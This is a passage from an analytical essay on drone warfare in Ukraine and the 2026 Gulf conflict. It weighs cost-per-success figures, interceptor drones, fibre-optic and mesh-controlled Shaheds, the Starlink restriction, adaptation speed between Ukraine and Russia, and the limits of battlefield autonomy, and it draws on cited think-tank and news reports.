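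Russia has adapted mainly by taking fewer risks with its ships. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Black Sea Fleet in the "Special Military Operation" in Ukraine* (2024) describes a fleet that devotes more of its effort to protection and detection. Frolova and Yakymiak see no meaningful Russian adaptation at sea, but they call the present balance temporary and expect Moscow to rebuild with smaller vessels and other weapons. Russia also attacks the Ukrainian coast from the air, and a Ukrainian naval officer told The Independent that these attacks come from Crimea every day or every other day. Ukraine has reopened its shipping routes, but Russia can use cheap drones against the ports they serve.

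Warships fit Zagorodnyuk's argument unusually well because they are few, large and slow to replace, and they have little room to hide in the Black Sea. An army has thousands of trucks and can lose dozens in a day and still fight. This difference may explain why functional defeat came much sooner at sea than on land.

### Shaheds over Ukraine, Poland and the Gulf

In the air, Russia uses cheap drones against Ukraine's costly defences. Zagorodnyuk says Russia sends hundreds of Shahed-type drones in a wave, and recently almost a thousand in a night, to exhaust those defences.

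*Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used Ukrainian air force data from September 2022 to December 2024 and found that about 90 percent of Russia's Shahed drones were shot down or otherwise failed. It put the price of a Shahed at $35,000, so if one in ten arrives, each target struck costs Russia about $350,000. The Kh-22, the best Russian missile on this measure, costs about $1 million per target struck.

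However, the missile does far more damage when it hits. It carries about 1,000 kilograms of explosive, compared with the Shahed's 50, so Russia pays roughly $1,000 for each kilogram delivered by missile and $7,000 for each kilogram delivered by drone. Shaheds are cost-effective against fragile targets such as electrical transformers but poorly suited to destroying a large factory. The data also include decoys, which Russia sends to draw fire. If many of the drones that failed were cheap decoys, real Shaheds perform better than CSIS calculates.

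Zagorodnyuk warns NATO by pointing to a night in September 2025 when, by his count, 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Several allies had to use aircraft, and stopping the drones cost far more than the drones themselves. He asks what those countries would do if the drones outnumbered their aircraft by ten to one. The question is fair, but an incursion of 19 drones was too small to show how they would cope with an attack on that scale.

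Iran came closer to doing so in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February, Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way drones before the ceasefire of 7 April, half of them at the United Arab Emirates, according to the Washington Institute. The defences stopped most of them. The Emirates had detected 812 drones by 3 March and intercepted 755, or 93 percent, according to figures that Reuters (2026) collected from Gulf defence ministries. The other 57 fell on Emirati territory. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that Kuwaiti air defences also shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake, a loss that a comparison of drone and missile prices would not include.

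Much of the commentary compared the Shahed drone, which costs $20,000 to $50,000, with the Patriot, an American air defence system whose missiles cost about $4 million each. NPR's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) describes costly interceptors shooting down Iranian drones and quotes Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, who says the price difference let Iran drive up America's costs. But CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* finds that Patriots were generally kept for use against missiles, while helicopters, aeroplanes and short-range weapons dealt with drones. The usual comparison therefore exaggerates the imbalance, although these other defences also cost money.

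The same analysis gives partial evidence of how drones fare against a dominant air force. Iranian launches fell steeply after the first four days, as American and Israeli aircraft bombed stocks, factories and launchers. Airpower therefore did much to reduce the drone campaign, although the remaining launches kept damaging energy facilities. Zagorodnyuk is right that control of the upper air did not make the Gulf states safe, but it did make their defence far easier than Ukraine's.

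Scarcity supports his case more strongly than price does, because even a country that can afford $4 million for a missile may have to wait for it to be built. Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine alone used about 700 in four winter months, according to Just Security. European officials feared that American demand in the Gulf would slow deliveries to Kyiv (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

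### Interceptor drones as the answer

Ukraine counters cheap attack drones with cheap interceptor drones. A ground crew finds the attacking drone by radar or sound, and a pilot steers a fast interceptor into it or detonates the interceptor nearby. Ukrainian officials reported that more than 100,000 interceptors were built in 2025, with success rates above 60 percent. In *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign*, CSIS urges the US military to copy the approach.

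For a while Ukraine seemed to be winning this contest. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March 2026. Russia launched about 2,500 drones in one week of May, but Ukraine was shooting them down at a high rate, and Russian launches then declined. Jet-powered Shaheds then set Ukraine back because they were too fast for many of the existing interceptors. Russia sent about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July.

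Ukraine's interception rate against the jets has since partly recovered. It was shooting down 55 percent of them in late September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*), though about a third still got through in October (Katola, 2026, *From laser to F-16 cannon*). In one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and stopped 91 percent of the other drones, according to General Staff figures reported in Vivdych (2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). That left 255 jets not shot down and roughly 70 slower drones not stopped.

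### Striking behind Russian lines

Ukraine also uses cheap mid-strike drones against costly supply lines behind the Russian front. NATO would normally attack such lines with aircraft and long-range missiles, but Zagorodnyuk argues that drones can do it without air superiority and keep doing it for longer.

In *Ukraine is winning the drone war with strike campaign behind Russian lines*, Bielieskov (2026) counted at least 365 such strikes in the year from March 2025. He worked from video released by Ukrainian units, so his count includes only strikes they chose to publicise. Almost half hit air defences, missile complexes or radars. Destroying a radar near the front can open a corridor for drones heading for factories and oil facilities deep inside Russia, so the two campaigns support each other. Bielieskov doesn't expect the campaign behind Russian lines to win the war.

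Ukraine's own reports also mostly count targets. *Overnight Blitz* (Dubovyk, 2026) describes an overnight operation in June 2026 in which Ukraine's drone forces said they had hit 26 logistics and energy targets, including rail links. These counts do not show how long a railway stayed closed or how many shells failed to reach the guns. The better evidence of an effect is the Institute for the Study of War's judgment that strikes on supply lines and air defences helped Ukraine's ground attacks in March. Peter Mitchell, an American air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says that long-range drones are crippling Russia's oil exports, but he gives no figure.

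In June 2025, Operation Spiderweb applied the Black Sea method to aircraft. Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred fairly simple drones into Russia by truck and launched them at several air bases. In his paper for the Carnegie Endowment that month, Zagorodnyuk wrote that the raid had damaged a significant percentage of Russia's strategic airpower, but he didn't say how many aircraft. He wants more raids like it because Russia cannot replace its bombers, whose airframes are on average more than 30 years old.

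As with ships, the targets were few and hard to replace. Spiderweb's drones were cheap, but getting them to the bases took a long secret operation, and Russia now knows to look for the next one. The raid also did not hit the weapons Russia uses most. Drones and air bombs vastly outnumbered missiles in the September 2026 week that Hyatt describes. Spiderweb may have helped keep the number of missiles low, though Russia's stocks and choice of tactics could explain it equally well.

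### What a success costs

The average cost of a success with any weapon is the unit price divided by the success rate, which is how the Shahed figure comes to $350,000. If an FPV drone costs $500 and only 20 to 40 percent reach their targets because of jamming, faults and bad weather, each one that reaches its target costs $1,250 to $2,500 on average. Watling found that a well-protected tank may survive ten hits, which would take 25 to 50 drones at those rates.

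| Task | Unit price | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FPV reaches its target | $500 | 20–40% | $1,250–2,500 |
| FPVs hit one tank ten times | $500 | 20–40% | $12,500–25,000 |
| An interceptor drone downs a Shahed | $2,500 | 60% | about $4,200 |
| A Patriot missile downs a Shahed | $4 million | assumed 100% | $4 million |

The tank is still worth far more than the drones, although a workshop may repair it and return it to the crew. For the interceptor, the table uses Just Security's price for the Sting, a Ukrainian model, and the lower end of the official success rate. The Sting's maker told Fox News that it costs as little as $1,400 and works 90 percent of the time, which would bring the cost per Shahed shot down below $1,600. Zelensky estimated that cost at about $10,000 in an interview quoted in razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds*.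 Even on his estimate, the defender spends less than a third of what the attacker spent. With a Patriot, the defender spends more than a hundred times what the attacker spent, and twice that if the crew fires two missiles, as US forces often do according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*.

These calculations leave out most of the people and equipment involved. One person can launch and control an interceptor drone, while a Patriot battery needs around 90 for sustained operation, according to Tom's Hardware. But a Patriot covers a much larger area, and a country that relies on interceptor drones needs a great many crews and radars to cover the same ground. FPV attacks also need reconnaissance drones, and pilots who could be attacking other targets. Success rates from manufacturers or published video are also generous, because few units post their misses.

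The biggest omission is the value of what the defender saves. Mitchell agrees that firing a Patriot at a $500 drone is unsustainable, but says an interceptor's price should be weighed against the loss it prevents. JINSA, an American security think tank, estimates that air defences prevented $15 billion of property damage in the Israeli-Iranian war of June 2025, far more than the interceptors cost. Firing a $4 million missile at a Shahed makes sense if the drone is about to hit a power station and nothing cheaper is in range, but it proves a mistake if the launcher is then empty when a ballistic missile arrives the next night. Cheap interceptors are valuable mainly because they save the expensive missiles for targets that nothing else can stop.

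Zagorodnyuk predicted that drones would become more expensive and complex. This need not undermine his theory, because a more expensive drone can be better value if it gets through more often. In the November week that Vivdych reports, Ukraine failed to shoot down 23 percent of the jets and failed to stop 9 percent of other drones. If the slower drone costs $35,000, Russia could pay up to about $89,000 for a jet and still get as many drones past the defences for the same money. If a third of the jets had got through, as in October, the limit would have been nearly $130,000. Both limits assume that the two kinds are equally likely to hit something once they are past the defences, but the jet's advantage shrinks as Ukraine gets better at intercepting it.

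The defender's costs are rising too. Shooting down one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). Horowitz and Schwartz therefore recommend combining large numbers of cheap weapons with expensive ones that an enemy cannot easily find, such as submarines and stealth aircraft. Russia seems willing to pay for better drones in bulk. Zelensky said in September that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, far more than the Houthis could afford.

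## How fast Ukraine and Russia adapt

When jet-powered Shaheds outran Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones in the summer of 2026, Ukraine needed several months to catch up. Zagorodnyuk thinks races like this now decide battles. A unit learns in combat that something has stopped working, perhaps because the enemy has started jamming its radio frequency. Engineers change the drone, the unit flies the new version, and the enemy looks for a counter. In his 2026 paper, Zagorodnyuk writes that "the decisive advantage" goes to whoever can shorten this loop.

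Zagorodnyuk says that a design change can take months, weeks or sometimes days. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, similarly estimated two weeks to three months, according to the think tank CEPA. Both estimates are for developing a new drone or a defence against one. Supplying it to most of an army takes far longer, and the side that does this first may gain more than the side that first developed it.

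### Two ways to organise innovation

Hundreds of Ukrainian firms and volunteer groups develop drones, and many are in constant contact with the units that fly them. Those units often have their own repair shops and stocks of parts, and pilots help modify their drones. Successful changes spread through messaging apps and personal contacts, with no need to wait for headquarters.

The workshops also make up for slow official purchasing. In UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, Artem Bielenkov, chief of staff of the Nemesis regiment, complained about equipment that arrives six months late, "when it's already obsolete". His regiment works with more than thirty small manufacturers.

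The Russian state plays a much larger part in choosing and mass-producing weapons than Ukraine's does. Valentyn Badrak, who directs a Ukrainian defence research centre, thinks Russia competes by copying and scaling, where its larger industry helps it, according to razomua.media's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away*. Ukraine has trouble matching this because big factories are targets for missiles. Zagorodnyuk told One Decision that Ukraine sometimes cannot build a large plant because Russia would hit it the next day. He favours manufacturing more in Western countries and doing some of the assembly in Ukraine.

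Central control has caused problems for Russia too. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that Russia moved drone crews from its ordinary brigades into a new, separate branch, which left the brigades with fewer drones and pilots. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, said a four-month drive to recruit Russian students reached only 16 percent of its target. The elite Rubikon units lowered their entry standards to grow quickly.

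### Jamming and the fibre-optic drone

Both armies spent heavily in 2024 on jammers to protect vehicles from FPV drones. Engineers on both sides hoped to get around the jamming with AI software that locks on to a target, so that the drone can finish its flight without a radio link. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) explains that this software was often less reliable than a good pilot and needed more expensive hardware. Russian engineers instead tried connecting the drone to its pilot with a fiber-optic cable.

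Russia first used a fibre-optic drone at scale in August 2024, in its own Kursk Oblast, where Ukraine had just occupied territory. The drone came from a volunteer technology project founded by the political scientist Aleksey Chadaev, so Russia's system is less state-led than Zagorodnyuk implies when he contrasts the two countries. By late winter, Russia was using these drones to watch every Ukrainian supply route in the area. A Ukrainian medic there said nobody could deliver ammunition or provisions, and soldiers believed the drones did much to make the Ukrainian position untenable. Kursk is one of the better examples of adaptation deciding a battle, although Russia had also stepped up its ground assaults.

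Ukraine presented its own fibre-optic spool, the Silkworm, in late February 2025. In March, the Ukrainian commander Kyrylo Veres estimated that only about one in ten Ukrainian drone units were using the technology effectively. By September 2026, fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*). Ukraine had its own version within about six months but took much longer to bring it into wide use. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, which as a whole still relied on fibre-optic cable far less than Russia's did in May 2026.

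The cable needs a bigger, slower drone that soldiers can shoot down more easily, and the fibre glints in sunlight, which can lead the enemy back to the pilot. The price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to $2,500. Both armies buy most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers. Wiggins (2026) reports that Russian technicians fill the hollow centre of the spool with explosive, while Ukrainian engineers use the space for electronics.

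### The Shahed and its radio link

Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 kilometres an hour, according to Mukhina (2026). Zagorodnyuk said in the podcast that they carried 40 to 50 kilograms of explosive with "basically no proper guidance", and that Russia had since raised the load to 90 kilograms. Live control through a camera and a radio link was the more important change, because it lets a drone follow a train instead of only flying to a fixed destination.

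Russia first put the necessary modems on small foam drones called Gerberas in early 2025. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian defenders began finding the modems on Shaheds in July, and that Russia was routinely fitting them by September. In October the head of Ukraine's railways said Russia was using "very precise" Shahed-type drones against individual locomotives.

The modems form a mesh network, in which each drone relays signals for the others. The drones carry the pilot's commands from ground stations near the front or the border further into Ukraine, and send video back. If Ukraine jams or shoots down one drone, the signal can take another route. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND calls this "15-year-old consumer technology" in *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). He says the hard part is making it work over long distances while everything is moving.

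Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave Russia an easier way to do the same thing. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian units began putting Starlink terminals on Molniyas, cheap plywood and foam drones that normally fly about 30 kilometres, in November 2025. By January they were attacking vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. The institute says the larger BM-35 first flew with a terminal on 15 January. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, put its range at up to 500 kilometres. For Zagorodnyuk, this disproved the idea that long-range drones are just cheap cruise missiles, because a pilot can look around with one and change its target in flight.

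SpaceX restricted Starlink in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, at the Ukrainian government's request. By 5 February, the first terminals Ukraine had registered for its own forces were working and those used by Russian forces were not. A Ukrainian brigade in the south reported fewer Russian assaults and FPV flights, and Rubikon stopped giving the locations of its strikes. A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative.

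Russia already had a partial one. On the day of the restriction, Shaheds under mesh control hit a bus carrying miners in Dnipropetrovsk Oblast and killed at least 12 people. By late April these drones were reaching Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro and Odesa, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones* (2026). In September a jet-powered Geran-5, one of Russia's newest Shahed-type drones, struck a business centre in Kyiv while a second jet drone circled nearly three kilometres up, relaying the signal and filming.

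The commander's guess of six months was therefore reasonable for precise attacks on the capital, but too long for mesh control in general. The restriction still hurt Russia, because a mesh needs several drones in the air at once, some of them flying high, whereas a Starlink drone needed only its own terminal. Ukraine's most effective countermeasure that winter depended on a company's decision and a government register, which a brigade workshop could not have provided.

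Jet engines then made the same drones much harder to intercept. Ukraine had shot down 95 to 98 percent of propeller-driven Shaheds the previous winter, but on 31 August it stopped only 79 percent of all drones, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). A Ukrainian official said the country had only a few hundred interceptors fast enough for the newest models and needed thousands.

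By early December, Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of the jet-powered drones, but its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, called even the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Cheap interceptors contributed to the recovery, but Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*, also credits F-16 and Mirage fighters and mobile gun teams.

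Russia has kept changing the drone. A monitoring channel reported in September that the Geran-5 could steer by images of the ground, which would make jamming satellite navigation useless against it, though Ukrainian officials had not confirmed this (Zoria (2026), in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*). Mukhina reported in November that the newest jet drone may reach 1,000 kilometres an hour. A Ukrainian lawmaker quoted in the report wants missiles as well as interceptor drones to stop it.

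### Glide bombs with engines

Russia first made glide bombs by adding cheap wings and satellite navigation to old unguided bombs, which it had in huge numbers. This let aircraft release them from a safer distance. In October 2025 Russian Su-34 jets attacked Odesa Oblast with a longer-range type for the first time, and similar bombs hit Poltava Oblast and Mykolaiv that month. Beskrestnov identified a new model with a Chinese-made jet engine and a range of 100 to 180 kilometres. By February 2026, Russian and Ukrainian sources put the range at up to 200 kilometres, and a Ukrainian intelligence official had said Russia was working towards 400.

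Zagorodnyuk used these bombs as his first example of Russian innovation in the podcast. He said that adding an engine turns the bomb into a mid-strike drone carrying 250 or 500 kilograms. Beskrestnov says the new model carries only 100 kilograms, so Zagorodnyuk may have been thinking of the older bombs. Russia planned to make just 500 of the longer-range versions in 2025, and it can drop more than 1,500 air bombs in a week. Unless production has grown enormously, most of its glide bombs still have no engine.

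Ukraine cannot solve this problem by jamming, as it might with a radio-controlled drone, and the Institute for the Study of War says Ukraine needs more air defences to shoot the bombs down. Zagorodnyuk also wants an equivalent weapon that Ukraine can use without controlling the air. He describes a drone that would do the work of a small guided bomb but take off by itself. Ukraine's FP-2, a mid-strike drone with a 107-kilogram warhead, is close to what he describes.

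### Who has led, and for how long

| Technology | Who led | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Basic FPV drones | Ukraine | Russia copied them and raised production |
| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, from August 2024 | Ukraine had its own by February 2025, but few units used them well |
| Jet-powered glide bombs | Russia, from October 2025 | Range reached 200 km by February 2026 |
| Starlink-controlled attacks far behind the front | Russia, in January 2026 | Ended with the February restriction |
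| Mid-strike drones | Ukraine, in early 2026 | Shrinking by mid-year, in Badrak's view |
| Jet-powered attack drones | Russia, from June 2026 | Ukraine was shooting down 80% by December |

In November 2025 Zagorodnyuk warned that Ukraine was in "a reactive mode", looking for answers to weapons Russia was already using while Russia prepared the ones it would bring out four to six months later. By April 2026 he thought Ukraine was ahead in some areas and Russia in others.

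Events in the spring justified his more hopeful view. Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had closed the gap for a while in 2025 but never overtaken Ukraine, which had since surged ahead in some uses of small drones. Putiata said that Ukrainian strikes had forced Russia to move depots and command posts from 60–80 kilometres behind the front to 100 kilometres or more.

The advantage did not last. Sedlák (2026) warned in July, in *Ukraine is in danger of losing its innovation edge over Russia*, that the gap was narrowing. He argues that once both sides adapt quickly, new weapons lose their surprise and industrial depth matters more. By then, Russia had built a drone force of 100,000 people, modeled on Ukraine's. That summer, jet drones put Ukraine back in the reactive position Zagorodnyuk had described, and it spent the autumn working its way out.

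These reversals suggest that speed of design matters less than his paper implies. His fuller formula in the podcast was to be creative, then fast, and then "scale like crazy". In August, Ukraine had an interceptor that was fast enough, but it had too few of them. A Ukrainian military spokesperson made the same point in September in *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026). The adaptation cycle that affects battles seems to end when most units have the new weapon, and Russia has often been faster at scaling up.

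### Western delays and the case for controls

Western armies usually write a list of requirements, invite bids, and then develop, test and produce a weapon before troops receive it. Zagorodnyuk considers this far too slow for a war like Ukraine's. He also objects to American contracts that leave maintenance data, software and diagnostics with the manufacturer, because soldiers then often cannot repair or modify their own equipment.

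Export licences also frustrate him. He said in the podcast that some have taken more than half a year, by which time Ukraine may need something else. Ben Wallace blamed old treaties that define missiles by their range. He said a Foreign Office lawyer had used such rules to hold up a simple British technology for months, though he would not name it.

Zagorodnyuk accepts that limits on repair protect intellectual property and safety standards. The case for export controls is stronger, because Russian drones carry Chinese mesh radios, Russian glide bombs have Chinese engines, and for about three months Russian pilots flew drones through an American satellite network. Ukraine benefited greatly when SpaceX finally checked who was using its terminals. Range limits also make more sense than Wallace allowed. If cheap drones can now hit moving targets at distances that once required strategic weapons,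 as Zagorodnyuk says, officials have good reason to look closely at a simple guidance kit. But he complains mainly about delay, and a government could decide in weeks instead of months and still refuse a licence.

Ukraine's decentralised system also shows why armies test weapons formally. Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*, reports that eight Ukrainian firms said their interceptors were ready for Russia's jet-powered drones in the winter before Russia sent them in large numbers, but combat proved the firms wrong. Competition between eight firms can produce a better design, but eight teams may also repeat the same mistakes. An FPV commander learning to use fibre-optic drones in 2025 was still testing spools from several manufacturers and had no simple routine for his crews. Teams from different units also jam each other's drones because nobody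 coordinates who switches on what. A stricter system would prevent some of this waste but would also slow changes down.

### How much of it is autonomous

Zagorodnyuk is cautious about autonomy because, he writes, fully autonomous weapons often perform below expectations. He adds that for now "much of the 'intelligence' behind drone warfare is still human". He was less cautious five months earlier, when he said the Shahed already had artificial intelligence and "swarm intelligence".

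Russia's attacks fit the restrained version better. Human pilots watching live video fly the drones that hunt targets over Kyiv, and software helps manage the group. Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, Colonel Pavlenko, told Janes that Russia struggles to attack one distant area with more than ten piloted drones at once. It may launch hundreds together, but they arrive at different times, which gives defenders time to react. He distinguishes these mass attacks from a true swarm, in which drones would coordinate among themselves.

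Ukraine's weapons increasingly use AI. The Hornet, a drone from a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can carry out part of an attack by itself. It costs about $5,000 and flies up to 200 kilometres. In May 2026 Ukraine's Azov Corps published video of Hornets hunting Russian supply vehicles up to 160 kilometres behind the front. The Hornet's AI is much more advanced than the unreliable target-locking software of 2024, but it still helps a human crew more than it replaces one.

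Mykhailo Fedorov wants to go much further. He promoted drones as a minister from 2022 and ran the defence ministry for six months until his dismissal in July 2026 (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). In September he launched the Army of Robots, a venture that combines investment, research and production and aims to replace people on the battlefield. He announced it with an AI-generated video of hypothetical machines (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

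Fedorov aims to have a humanoid robot kill a Russian soldier within six months, by around March 2027, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*. Zagorodnyuk also expects autonomy to increase the effects of drone warfare as the technology matures, so the two men differ mostly on timing. One robot could meet Fedorov's target, but replacing the infantry would take thousands that work reliably in mud and under jamming, and Ukraine would have to build them at a scale it has struggled to reach with interceptors.
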